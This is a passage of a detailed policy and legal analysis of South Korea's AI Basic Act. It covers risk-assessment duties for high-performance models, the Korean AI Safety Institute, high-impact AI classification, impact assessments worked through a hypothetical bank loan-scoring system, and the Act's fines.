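For the example model, a useful submission would contain the list of risks, the tests and their results, the safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk and the plan for incidents. It would also have to justify the compute figure. The draft guideline accepted a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate or a calculation from hardware logs. The developer could calculate 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP from the formula and check it against its records of how long the chips ran.

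### What Article 32 leaves out

Article 32 has no approval step. Under the 2025 timetable, MSIT might first read about the example model's risks three months after confirmation, when millions of people could already be using it.

Article 32 also doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. The Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) official list of the Act's articles has a separate heading for verifying and certifying AI safety (Article 30), but that heading uses the word "support", while Article 32's uses "obligation". Kim Myung-joo's comments to 김 also suggest that Article 32 gives the institute no right to test models. He said that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate a model, and that access to models before release is a problem still to be solved.

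The developer does not have to publish its assessment either, but it must submit the results to the ministry. The website disclosures in the 2025 drafts applied to businesses that operate high-impact AI, so the example bank's customers would learn nothing about the model from Article 32.

Article 32 does not expressly require a developer to withhold a model it judges too dangerous. A lawyer could argue that the word "mitigate" implies such a duty when no safeguard works, since keeping the model off the market is then the only mitigation left. This argument has some merit but is weak, because the article sets no maximum level of risk. A company could report in good faith that its model is very dangerous, describe its safeguards, and still release it.

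There is a case for not requiring approval before release. A state that approves models needs staff who can quickly tell safe models from dangerous ones, or it will delay harmless products for months. If the staff can't examine the models, approval will mostly give false reassurance. The strength of this argument depends a lot on what the Korean AI Safety Institute can do.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

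The institute opened on 27 November 2024, almost two months before the Act was enacted. Article 12 of the Act then gave it a legal basis. The institute evaluates risks and supplies evidence that companies and the government use to decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions. Kim Myung-joo told 김 that the institute itself neither permits nor stops releases.

By Kim's account, the institute has evaluated the safety of models in the government's programme to build Korean foundation models. It also helped evaluate AI systems for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before deployment, and studied agent safety with a Singaporean research body. Kim gave no evaluation results in the interview, so his account is evidence that the institute is active but not that the models are safe. Most of the work he listed was also domestic, whereas the companies most likely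 to exceed 10^26 FLOP are foreign.

Korean testing can still add to what foreign laboratories do. The same model can give different safety results in Korean and in English, Kim said, so a good score abroad doesn't show how it behaves for Korean users. He wants other countries to recognise Korean results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market.

The institute (K-AISI) also publishes policy research. Its *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) presents a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The guide is useful to Korean developers that sell in Europe because, although the code is voluntary, a company that ignores it may find it harder to prove that it complies with EU law.

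The institute's quarterly forecasts are less convincing. K-AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) describes a keyword analysis of news reports from November 2025 to January 2026. "Regulation" was the most central term, and the institute concluded that AI safety was moving from voluntary promises to formal government. That may be true, but news keywords mainly measure what journalists write about, and the AI Basic Act took effect during those three months.

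Kim has asked the government for a testing facility, cut off from outside networks, where companies could run risky evaluations without endangering other systems. Testing agents takes more computing power than testing a model's answers, because the tasks are longer and evaluators have to repeat them many times. He also doesn't think the institute can do all the testing itself. Judging whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different experts from judging whether it is addictive for teenagers, so he wants specialist private firms to do some of it.

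The budget for this work is small. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from MSIT. The ministry's 2027 budget proposal allocates 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The safety money also covers deepfakes, ethics and impact assessment, so the figure is not the institute's own budget.

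The ratio exaggerates the neglect somewhat. A single project to buy servers with AI chips accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and without it the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Chips are also expensive compared with evaluators, so there is no reason to expect equal budgets. Safety spending is rising by 36% in a year, although spending on performance and infrastructure is rising by 116%.

The absolute figure is more worrying, since 27.4 billion won is about $20 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example model's 35 days on 100,000 chips would cost $168 million, roughly eight times what the ministry proposes to spend on AI safety in a year. The institute could test a model without matching its developer's spending, but with this little money it could probably examine only a few frontier models thoroughly, even if their developers gave it access.

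### Reaching a developer outside Korea

If the developer of the example model is in California and has no office in Korea, MSIT needs a contact in the country. Article 36 therefore requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to appoint a Korean representative, whose role CSET describes as liaising with the government. According to Korean press reports from January 2026, the requirement applies to companies that meet any one of three thresholds: worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI sales of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea.

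While the decree was still a draft, BSA objected to its use of worldwide revenue. A worldwide revenue test covers some odd cases, such as a huge foreign manufacturer with one small AI product and few Korean customers. The test makes more sense for Article 32, because the danger of a very capable model doesn't depend on how much of it the developer sells in Korea.

The representative submits the Article 32 results to MSIT, handles requests to confirm whether an AI is high-impact, and supports the company's measures for high-impact AI. It doesn't have to test or assess anything itself, and the company remains responsible if the representative breaks the rules. The representative can only pass on what the company sends, which makes the 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents harder to meet. A company that learns of an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday in California must get its report to MSIT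 by Sunday morning in Seoul.

Kim Myung-joo wants a further procedure for incidents that happen abroad but harm people in Korea, so that Korean investigators receive the information and can look into the incidents.

The size tests also leave a gap. A well-funded start-up could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and release it for anyone to download. It might have no sales, and no count of its Korean users because they would run the model on their own machines. The start-up could be required to submit a full set of safety results to MSIT under Article 32, but not to appoint anyone in Korea to submit them.

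## Deciding whether a use is high-impact AI in South Korea

To decide whether a system is high-impact AI, the AI Basic Act's other category, a company has to determine whether the use falls in a field that Article 2(4) lists and, if so, whether the system could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A use is high-impact only if it falls within a listed field and could seriously harm people. A program that predicts how much printer paper a hospital needs may fall within the health-care field, but it isn't high-impact because its mistakes wouldn't hurt anyone. A companion chatbot could seriously harm a lonely teenager and still fall outside the category, because no listed field covers companionship.

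### The listed fields

Article 2(4), in CSET's translation, covers these fields:

- (a) energy supply
- (b) the production of drinking water
- (c) systems for providing and using health care
- (d) the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones
- (e) the safe running of nuclear facilities and handling of nuclear materials
- (f) the analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
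- (g) judgments or evaluations that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- (h) the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- (i) decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service or what they pay
- (j) the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school
- (k) any other field that the Enforcement Decree adds

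That makes ten named fields and one open one. Press reports also tend to give the number as ten, but they count differently. Seoul Shinmun (2026) lists eleven items under the heading of ten because it separates hiring from lending. Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* also separates them but omits medical devices, so it lists ten. A device maker that relied on Bizhankook's list might wrongly conclude that the Act didn't mention its products.

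CSET translated the Act as it stood in January 2025, and parliament has amended it since. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* highlights changes from the January 2026 amendment, including a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes, but lists no new high-impact fields among them. MSIT's guideline on operators' duties also lists only the same ten fields, so the decree has apparently not added any.

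The same guideline shortens field (g) to hiring and loan screening. This is risky because the statute lists hiring and loans as examples of a wider class of judgments about people, and several of the hardest cases depend on how wide that class is.

### How serious the risk has to be

The Act has no numerical threshold for the second step. MSIT published a draft guideline on classification in September 2025, which Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) summarises. Under the draft, a company looks at the system's purpose, its functions and the context of its use, and then judges the risk by two factors:

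- the essential nature of the rights and interests at stake
- how far the risk is heightened

The first factor is how severe the harm could be, which is greater for a system that can kill a patient than for one that recommends films. A loan-scoring system falls between them because wrongly refusing a loan can affect a person's property and, if the errors fall mostly on one group, the right to equality.

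The second factor implies a comparison, presumably with the same work done without AI. Suppose the example bank's staff wrongly refused 3% of creditworthy applicants and the AI wrongly refuses 2%, so the average risk has fallen. If the AI wrongly refuses 8% of creditworthy applicants who have gaps in their employment, and the staff wrongly refused 3% of them, the risk to that group has still more than doubled. A bank that calculates only the average would miss that increase.

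According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft recommended measuring risk with indicators but not relying on them entirely. Companies were also to consider the system's positive effects and whether society accepts the use. These last two considerations don't belong in this step. Benefits are a reason to allow a system, but classifying it as high-impact doesn't ban it. A diagnostic tool that saves thousands of patients and seriously harms a few is probably worth using, but the company should still have to manage that harm.

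MSIT revised the guideline on 29 January 2026, so a company should check the current wording before relying on the draft. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a lawyer's checklist, advises companies to record how severe and how likely a harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. Reversibility is a useful addition for lending, because a bank can correct a wrongful credit card refusal in a week but can't restore a house that an applicant lost to another buyer after being wrongly refused a mortgage.

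Companies still find this step hard to apply. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) cites Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, who says people can reasonably differ over what counts as a "significant impact". He wants lawmakers to define it in a statute or binding regulation instead of leaving it to a ministerial notice. Binding criteria would also make it harder for officials to change the category's scope at a press briefing, which is roughly what happened in January.

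### When a person makes the final decision

At MSIT's briefing of 20 January, Kim Kyeong-man described a much smaller category than the list of fields suggests. He said that an AI is high-impact only if it does seriously risky work in a field such as energy, nuclear power or transport and also runs with no human involvement. In his examples, reported by ZDNet Korea, a self-driving system of level 4 or above might qualify, but hiring recommendations and aids to loan screening would not, because a person makes the final decision. MSIT said that, on these criteria, the law effectively regulated no AI at that time.

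The level 4 car is high-impact on any reading. It drives itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and doesn't need a person to take over. Driving is a vehicle's main operation, a mistake can kill, and nobody in the car checks its decisions.

A loan score that a bank employee reviews is much harder to classify, because Article 2(4) doesn't mention full automation. The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems with "various levels of autonomy" that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a person normally decides whether to follow a recommendation. Field (g) covers evaluations as well as judgments, and a credit score is an evaluation even if an employee makes the final decision.

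If a human decision always took a system outside the Act, much of what the other fields cover would also be excluded, and there would be little reason to list them. Police officers normally check a face match before they arrest someone, doctors read the output of diagnostic software, and teachers confirm grades.

Korean lawmakers have expressly limited a rule to full automation before. Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse certain decisions or demand an explanation of them, but only where a completely automated system made the decision, as the law firm Hwawoo explained that year. The AI Basic Act has no such phrase. If MSIT reads the same limit into it, a loan applicant whose file an employee reviewed will have no right under Article 37-2 and no protection under the rules on high-impact AI.

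The exclusion also fits badly with Article 34, which requires companies to arrange human supervision of high-impact AI. The guideline on operators' duties accepts constant intervention as one form of supervision. But if a company met the duty by putting a person in charge of every decision, its AI would no longer count as high-impact and the duty would no longer apply. The guideline also includes a worked example for recruitment, which suggests that MSIT doesn't expect most recruitment tools to fall outside the law. This is only weak evidence, because MSIT could answer that the example is meant for fully automated hiring.

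The official position is partly sensible, because a careful reviewer catches mistakes and so lowers the risk, which counts in the second step. But that makes human review one factor among several, and its weight should depend on how good the review is. A driver-assistance system that steers on a motorway leaves a person in charge, so Kim's test would exclude it, even though the driver may have one second to correct a fatal error.

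In January, Bizhankook found the same disagreement in the industry. Some would count a system as high-impact only if no human takes part in the final decision, while others would include every algorithm that threatens fundamental rights. The second view is too broad because the statute limits high-impact AI to the fields it lists.

A better test is the one that Kang Ji-won raised at the November seminar, as 김 reported: how much the score influenced the result.

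If each employee at the example bank reviews 240 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, there is already reason to doubt that they look far beyond the AI's score. The bank could measure the score's influence by asking staff to decide 1,000 applications without seeing the scores, then to decide them again after seeing the scores. If 180 decisions change, the AI determines almost a fifth of the outcomes. If only 5 change, the staff are making the decisions. No Korean rule specifies a threshold between 5 and 180, but either result would be more informative than the fact that an employee clicked "approve".

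### Insurance, investing and staff assignment

Kang uses his other examples to test the boundaries of field (g), without arguing that all of them should be high-impact. He wants the law to specify the tasks it covers so that companies can predict whether a use is high-impact.

Insurance pricing arguably falls in the field, because a system that sets a premium evaluates the customer and changes what they are obliged to pay under a contract. Whether the effect is serious then depends on the product. An extra 3% on phone insurance is trivial, but a health insurance premium that someone with a chronic illness can't afford is serious. If an insurer uses one system for both products, its use for health insurance could be high-impact while its use for phone insurance is not.

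Automated investing fits the field less well. It can lose a customer's savings, but it mostly judges shares, whereas hiring and loan assessments judge a person. A court guided by those two examples would probably hesitate to extend the field to share trading. The questionnaire that sorts customers into cautious and adventurous investors comes closer, since it evaluates the customer directly. Automated investing would meet Kim's test, because it runs without a person. The statute names loan scoring, but loan scoring would have trouble meeting the test because an employee usually takes part.

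Staff assignment concerns employees who already have a contract. A system that assigns cashiers to tills does not significantly affect anyone's rights, but one that moves people to night shifts or to another city changes what their employer can demand of them. One that selects people for dismissal affects them at least as much as a hiring tool would. "Personnel decisions" is therefore too broad a category to classify as a whole, and a company would have to assess each use separately.

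### A lender that "provides" no AI

A lender that builds its own scoring system could use the argument Kang described, that it provides loans and not AI. If this succeeds, the lender doesn't have to apply the two-step test for high-impact AI. MSIT's guideline supports the argument by defining an AI service as one that lets people use an AI with functions such as analysis, prediction or recommendation. A loan applicant doesn't use the scoring system and may not know that it exists.

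The strongest reply is the purpose of the list. Lawmakers named loan assessment because it affects applicants, and the Act has a separate term, "affected person", for people whose lives, safety or rights an AI product or service significantly affects. A reading that protects applicants when a lender buys its scoring system from a vendor, but not when the lender builds its own, makes no sense as policy. The word "provide" still allows this reading, because a vendor clearly provides AI to the lender.

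According to MSIT's guideline, a business that builds a general-purpose model into its own system and provides the resulting high-impact system counts as a high-impact AI *developer*, because it has changed the model's purpose too much to be only a deploying operator. On this view, the example bank developed the loan-scoring system, even though another company trained the model. If the bank can then say that it doesn't provide the system to anyone, no company has any high-impact duties for the AI assessment of the loan applicant.

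Critics with very different interests object to how the Act divides these roles. Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, a civil-society group, said in a January 2026 interview, *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, that the Act's biggest flaw is its exemption for hospitals and companies that use AI directly. She treats the exemption as settled, whereas Kang sees it as an argument that lawmakers should rule out. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade body, called the term "AI business operator" too broad and asked MSIT to separate developers from the deployers that build AI into services for end users. That would benefit CCIA members that develop models by shifting duties towards their customers. It would also give the example bank a clearer role, although the bank could still deny that a loan is an AI service.

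### Asking MSIT to confirm a classification

Article 33 requires a company to review in advance whether the AI it provides is high-impact. If it can't tell, it may ask MSIT to confirm the classification. A company that decides for itself that its system is high-impact can skip confirmation and start carrying out the duties, which include managing risks and protecting users.

MSIT has 30 days to answer and can extend this by up to 30 more. If the example bank files on 1 March, it should get an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April if MSIT uses the full extension. An expert committee can advise on difficult cases, but MSIT gives the answer.

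A request is only useful if it describes the use, not just the model. The lawyer's checklist suggests recording the inputs and outputs, the people affected, and the severity and frequency of possible harm, and attaching test results, contracts and a map of the decision process as evidence. For the example bank, the most important items would be the error rates for different groups and the results of the trial with hidden scores. MSIT would have to guess at both if the bank wrote only that "a large language model assists our staff".

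Companies have hardly used the procedure. Seoul Shinmun reported in September 2026 that MSIT had received only ten or so requests. Companies have asked MSIT's support desk about high-impact status far more often. It was the subject of 117 of the desk's 461 online consultations up to that month, according to 조.

Companies may have several reasons for making few formal requests. The desk is quicker, and MSIT is generally not imposing fines during the grace period. A company that took Kim's briefing at face value would also see little point in asking about any system with a human reviewer. Others may prefer to keep relying on their own favourable reviews rather than risk an unwelcome answer in writing. The low number of requests is therefore poor evidence that few Korean systems are high-impact.

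The example bank should probably treat its scoring system as high-impact without waiting for an answer. The statute lists loan assessment, a wrong refusal can do lasting damage, and an employee with two minutes per file is a weak safeguard. The bank could argue that the system isn't high-impact because of the human reviewer or the word "provide", but the first argument relies on an official's remarks and the second on a reading that MSIT or a court could reject. The bank has good reason to file a request before relying on either.

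It may soon be easier to predict whether a use is high-impact. An MSIT official told Seoul Shinmun on 17 September that the ministry was revising both its guidelines on high-impact AI, one on confirming the classification and one on the duties that follow. MSIT is collecting cases of harmful side effects to make the criteria more specific. Its internal target is January 2027, and it intends to publish by the middle of that year at the latest.

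New guidelines could settle, at least for MSIT's own practice, how much human review is enough and whether insurance pricing falls in field (g). They can do less about internal use, because the word "provide" is in the Act itself and a bank could challenge a non-binding guideline that stretched its meaning. Reliably covering internal use would take an amendment.

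## Managing risks and assessing effects on rights for high-impact AI in South Korea

Suppose the example bank accepts that its loan-scoring system is high-impact and that the AI Basic Act covers the bank. Article 34 then requires it to take measures to keep the system safe and trustworthy. Under Article 35, it should also assess, before launch, how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

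### The tasks in Article 34

Article 34 uses "shall", and under it the bank has to:

- write and run a risk-management plan
- plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as this is technically possible
- write and run a plan to protect users
- have people manage and oversee the system
- keep documents that prove it did these things

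The national AI strategy committee can add tasks, and MSIT's guideline on operators' duties explains how to carry out the existing ones. A ministerial notice also sets out details, but Article 34 only lets MSIT recommend that businesses follow it. A bank must by law have a risk-management plan, but a plan that departs from the notice may still be lawful.

The guideline defines risk management as identifying, analysing and evaluating risks and reducing them to an acceptable level, but it does not quantify "acceptable". Existing staff can do this alongside their other work, though preferably not the staff who build the system. Businesses above a certain size are supposed to have an independent internal unit or an outside body check the work.

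A bank that rents a model can't inspect its internal workings, but it can also use the guideline's advice for open-source models, which is to test the inputs and outputs, add filters, and be ready to switch to another model. To test the model, the bank could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in a gap in employment, then compare the scores.

The detail in an explanation can vary with the stakes. A refused mortgage calls for a detailed explanation, while a general description of the system is enough for a minor result. The limit of what is "technically possible" matters a lot for a language model, because it can explain a score fluently even when the explanation has little to do with how it reached the score. The bank would do better to change one detail of an application at a time and see which changes affect the score.

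The user-protection plan covers every stage from data collection to monitoring after launch. It includes a procedure for objections: a human expert reconsiders the decision, or staff use the system's logs to explain it. For human oversight, someone must have the authority to step in as soon as something goes wrong, and clear criteria for doing so, but nobody has to watch the system around the clock. The bank might suspend scoring if refusals in any group of applicants rise by a third in a week.

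Under Article 27 of the Enforcement Decree, the bank must keep its evidence for five years. It must also post, on its website or at its premises, the main points of its risk-management and explanation plans, its user-protection measures, and the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. It may leave out trade secrets.

### Dividing the work

The table follows Park's breakdown of the guideline.

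| Task | Developer | Deploying operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Full duty | Full duty |
| Explanation | Makes results explainable and describes the training data | Writes the explanation plan and carries it out |
| User protection | Data, system design, testing, monitoring and feedback | Data, testing, monitoring and feedback |
| Human oversight | Full duty | Full duty |
| Records | Full duty | Full duty |

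It is uncertain whether developers or deploying operators are responsible for guaranteeing users' rights. Park's table assigns this to developers, but the accompanying text assigns it to deploying operators. The guideline's answers to common questions support the text, since they make the deploying operator responsible for the objection procedure.

The decree treats a deploying operator as having done any of the first three tasks that its supplier has already carried out, as long as the operator doesn't materially change what the system does. The operator is still responsible for oversight and records. It can ask the developer for the documents it needs, but the developer only has to endeavour to cooperate, so a careful buyer would require cooperation in the contract.

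The example bank cannot rely on the model developer's measures, because that developer has taken none for loan scoring and the guideline treats the bank itself as the scoring system's developer. A bank that bought a finished scoring product and did not modify it could rely on the vendor's measures.

Park objects that the guideline gives developers jobs they can't do, such as monitoring systems that other companies run. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know whom to send its safety information to.

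A business can also satisfy Article 34 by complying with another law, but only where the decree allows it. According to Park, the decree fully or partly exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships if the business complies with the laws for its sector. These exemptions don't cover lending. The bank already has to protect personal data and appoint a privacy officer under the Personal Information Protection Act, and the guideline describes those duties as very similar to risk management. But they only address harm to privacy. The bank can reuse its existing documents and staff, but it must also address other risks, such as unfair loan refusals.

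### What "shall endeavour to" requires

Article 35 calls only for a genuine attempt at an assessment, so a business doesn't have to finish it, send it to MSIT, or hold back a system that does badly in it. Park adds that a breach can't lead to a corrective order, a suspension order or a fine.

Under a January 2026 amendment to this soft duty, the assessment *must* reflect the characteristics of groups that are vulnerable with respect to AI. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft decree that would add job seekers, farmers and women returning after a career break, among others, to these groups. MSIT planned for the decree to take effect on 21 July 2026. The addition matters for the example bank because employment gaps may lower the scores of women who left work to raise children.

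The Act encourages impact assessments through a commercial incentive rather than a penalty. State bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have undergone an impact assessment. This could help a company that sells marking software to public schools, although it does not guarantee the company a contract or a fixed number of extra points. The incentive offers no benefit to a private bank that sells loans to the public.

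The incentive may grow. Park notes that from 28 February 2027 a separate law will require public bodies to assess the AI they use, and a vendor that can provide a good assessment will save them work.

### Contents and steps

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, MSIT announced its guideline on impact assessment on 15 January 2025 and released it on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. The impact-assessment guideline quotes Article 28 of the decree, still in draft form, which prescribes seven contents:

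1. the people or groups whom the system may affect
2. the types of fundamental rights at stake
3. the nature and extent of the social and economic effects on those rights
4. how people use the system
5. the indicators used, and how the assessor reached the results
6. measures to prevent or reduce risks and make good any losses
7. a plan for improvements, if the results call for them

The business can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The guideline divides the work into three stages. In the preparation stage, the business checks whether its system is high-impact and describes the system, including whether people can refuse the AI or contest its results.

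In the main stage, the assessor first identifies the people the system affects directly, those it affects through someone else, and those who would normally be overlooked. The assessor then describes how the system works, from collecting data to learning from its errors, without yet judging any of it. Next, the assessor writes scenarios of how each function might harm someone. The assessor should include unlikely scenarios and match each one to the rights it could infringe before judging which are realistic. The business fills in a separate form for each scenario.

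The final stage covers follow-up measures, storing the documents and publishing the results. The guideline recommends a new assessment if the system's core functions or the people it affects change significantly. Businesses decide whether to assess services that were already running when the Act took effect.

### A short assessment for the example bank

As before, suppose the system wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants overall and 8% of those with employment gaps. If 50,000 creditworthy people apply each year and 5,000 of them have employment gaps, it wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 400 of whom have gaps. Its error rate for the other 45,000 applicants is 1.3%. These figures and the ones in the table are invented.

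Applicants are affected directly, and their families and guarantors indirectly. A seller who loses a house sale because the buyer couldn't get a mortgage might belong in the third group.

Some examples in the guideline's lists of rights closely fit lending. A system can affect the right to equality if it marks people down for where they live or for another proxy for a characteristic such as sex. It can affect property rights if an error produces a credit rating unrelated to the person's ability to pay. The assessor must always consider people's control over their personal information. Human dignity is too general to be useful here, because the assessor needs to know which specific right the system affects and how.

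| Harm | Right | Likelihood | Severity | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refusing applicants with employment gaps | Equality, property | 400 a year | High for a mortgage, lower for a credit card | A second employee reviews these refusals without seeing the score | 160 a year |
| Refusing someone because of a debt they have already repaid | Property | 100 a year | Moderate, since the bank can correct it | Applicants check their data before the decision | 20 a year |
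| Loan files leaking through the rented model | Control over personal information | Rare | High, since nobody can undo a leak | Remove names; ban the developer from keeping files | Low, but hard to estimate |

If the second review catches 60% of the mistakes, as assumed in the first row, the bank would still wrongly refuse 3.2% of creditworthy applicants with employment gaps, more than twice the rate for everyone else. The improvement plan could set a target of 2% within a year and name the manager responsible. Deleting the employment history might not achieve that target, because the model could infer a gap from an applicant's age and years of experience.

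The likelihood column is hard to fill in because the bank can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by lending to a small random sample of the people the system would refuse. That costs money, and a bank making only a reasonable effort might skip it and report that it had found no evidence of unfairness.

Nothing in Article 35 determines whether 160 wrongful refusals a year are acceptable, so the bank sets that limit itself.

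### Is the assessment too burdensome?

CCIA complained in October 2025 that the draft decree didn't specify whether developers or deployers should do the assessment. It wanted deployers to take the lead, with developers making reasonable efforts to supply technical information. It also asked MSIT to accept equivalent assessments under international standards, so companies don't do the same work twice.

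In the January guideline's example of a company that builds a student-assessment product on another company's model, the company selling the product, rather than the model's developer or the school, assesses the effects on rights. A business can use an assessment done under EU law or an ISO standard as evidence, although MSIT has not yet decided when it will formally recognise one.

The complaint that a duty is "burdensome" is weak when nobody can be fined for neglecting it, but it is stronger against Article 34. CCIA objected to the related rule on public posting, arguing that the Act never mentions publication and that the exemption for trade secrets does not protect security details and other sensitive information. The security concern is fair because a public description of how a bank detects manipulated applications would help people who want to manipulate them. But CCIA's proposal that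 companies disclose information "where appropriate" would let a company decide never to disclose it.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Park finds that operators must follow the same broad procedures for very different uses, although a refused borrower needs to know the criteria for the decision and a railway needs test results and incident logs. Park also points out that a company that only resells a system has to imagine how its customers will use it. A start-up that sells one scoring product to 50 lenders doesn't know who applies to each of them, so it would have to guess at much of its assessment.

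### Protecting the bank or the applicant

The Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and Article 34 requires a plan to protect users, not affected persons. A chatbot subscriber is usually both the user and the affected person, but in lending these are different parties.

MSIT has widened the gap by reading "deploying operator" narrowly. Park explains that the ministry's classification guideline treats businesses that use AI internally to produce their own goods and services as users rather than deploying operators. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives the example of someone who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora and, as a user, has no duties as an AI business. A bank that uses a score to decide on a loan is in much the same position.

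In a simpler version of the example, a vendor sells the bank a finished loan-scoring product. Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor and the bank would both have duties that protect the applicant. On MSIT's reading of Korean law, the vendor has the duties, and the bank is the user the vendor must protect. The applicant is, on the same reading, an affected person to whom the bank owes nothing under Article 34.

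The bank and the applicant also want different things from the system. The bank loses some interest income when the system refuses a good customer, but the whole loan when it accepts a bad one, so it may be happy with a cautious system that wrongly refuses 400 people with employment gaps. A vendor could explain the scores to the bank, answer its complaints and compensate it for faults without helping any of the 400. The bank needs this protection least, since it can negotiate a contract and sue the vendor for breaking it.

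Park slightly overstates the case in concluding that the impact assessment is the only rule in the Act that protects affected persons. The operator-duty guideline defines risk by the harm to people, not users, so the vendor's risk-management plan should cover wrongful refusals. But this doesn't give an applicant an explanation or anyone to complain to. The duty that focuses on the applicant's rights is the impact assessment under Article 35, which carries no penalty.

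MSIT's reading has a reasonable motive. If every business that uses AI internally were a deploying operator, a small firm that bought recruitment software would need a risk-management plan and five years of records. Park attributes the reading to concern about such burdens across the economy. Exempting small businesses would have addressed much of that concern while keeping banks and hospitals within the law.

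According to Park, MSIT's operator-duty guideline tells businesses to consider affected persons when a system directly affects someone other than its user, and recommends collecting their opinions every three or six months. Park notes that the Act provides no basis for this, so a vendor that ignored the advice would probably be safe.

The second response, the government's AI action plan of February 2026, goes further. In it, MSIT and the national AI strategy committee call for an amendment that would replace "user" with "affected person" and clarify the duties of developers, distributors and deployers. MSIT has set up a task force to amend the Act, but Park is unsure how much of the proposal will reach the final bill.

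Changing whom the law protects would help the applicant only if the bank also gained duties, because the vendor never meets the applicant and can't reconsider a refusal. Critics disagree about how far those duties should go. Park would move the impact assessment to the organisations that use AI, but suggests starting with public bodies, which would leave out a private bank and rely on financial regulation to protect its customers. In her January interview, Chang Yeo-kyung wanted the people affected to take part in the assessments, which for the example bank would mean asking people with employment gaps about the scoring system before using it on them. She also wanted the National Human Rights Commission to be involved so that MSIT, which she sees as taking industry's perspective, isn't in charge alone.

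## What follows when a Korean duty is not met

Suppose the developer of the example model releases it in Korea without assessing its risks. Before MSIT can fine the developer, it must investigate the facts and issue a suspension or corrective order under Article 40, as Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* explains. If the developer ignores the order, MSIT can fine it up to 30 million won under Article 43.

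### Which breaches lead directly to a fine

According to Chambers, Article 43(1) contains three grounds for a fine: ignoring an order, failing to give users advance notice under the transparency rules, and, for a foreign company above the size thresholds, failing to appoint a Korean representative. MSIT can fine a company on the last two grounds without first issuing an order. The last row of the table is based on Park.

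| Breach | MSIT's first step | When MSIT can fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service uses AI | Fine | At once |
| No Korean representative | Fine | At once |
| No risk assessment for high-performance AI (Article 32) | Order | If the company ignores the order |
| No risk-management plan for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Order | If the company ignores the order |
| No impact assessment for high-impact AI (Article 35) | None | Never |

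The Act's treatment of missing labels on AI-generated images or video is less clear. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, writes that breaches of the labelling rules can lead to a fine, but Chambers mentions a fine only for missing advance notice. Chambers is probably right, since it cites the exact paragraph. If so, a company that publishes an unlabelled deepfake would receive an order before any fine.

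MSIT can fine a company at once for leaving a notice out of an app, but it must issue an order before it can fine one for skipping all the safety work on a very powerful model. The difference seems odd, but anyone can check whether a notice exists, whereas Article 32 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. With an order, MSIT tells the company what it has to do before punishing it for not doing it. The drawback is that a company can skip the assessment, wait to see whether MSIT investigates, and avoid the fine by doing the work late, when people may already have been using the model for a year.

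A suspension order could cost a company far more than a fine. If the breach is running an unassessed model, stopping it could mean taking the model offline in Korea. But the fine for ignoring a suspension order is also capped at 30 million won, unless MSIT can keep issuing orders and fining the company each time.

A foreign company that MSIT has fined for ignoring an order may also have to appoint a Korean representative, according to the International Trade Administration. This partly closes the gap for a start-up that gives away a model above 10^26 FLOP and has no Korean sales. MSIT could order the start-up to submit its safety results, fine it for refusing, and then fine it again for not appointing a representative. The two fines would total at most 60 million won, and MSIT would struggle to collect them from a company with no assets in Korea.

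### How the fine compares with revenue

One of the thresholds for appointing a representative is worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won. The maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003% of that, or about 16 minutes of revenue. A separate threshold is 10 billion won in AI sales, and the maximum fine is 0.3% of that, or a little over one day's sales.

The fine is also tiny compared with the cost of training. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the example developer spent $200,000 an hour on a 35-day run. The maximum fine would pay for six or seven minutes of it. Months of testing by security experts would cost many times more than the fine, so the fine alone gives the developer no financial reason to test.

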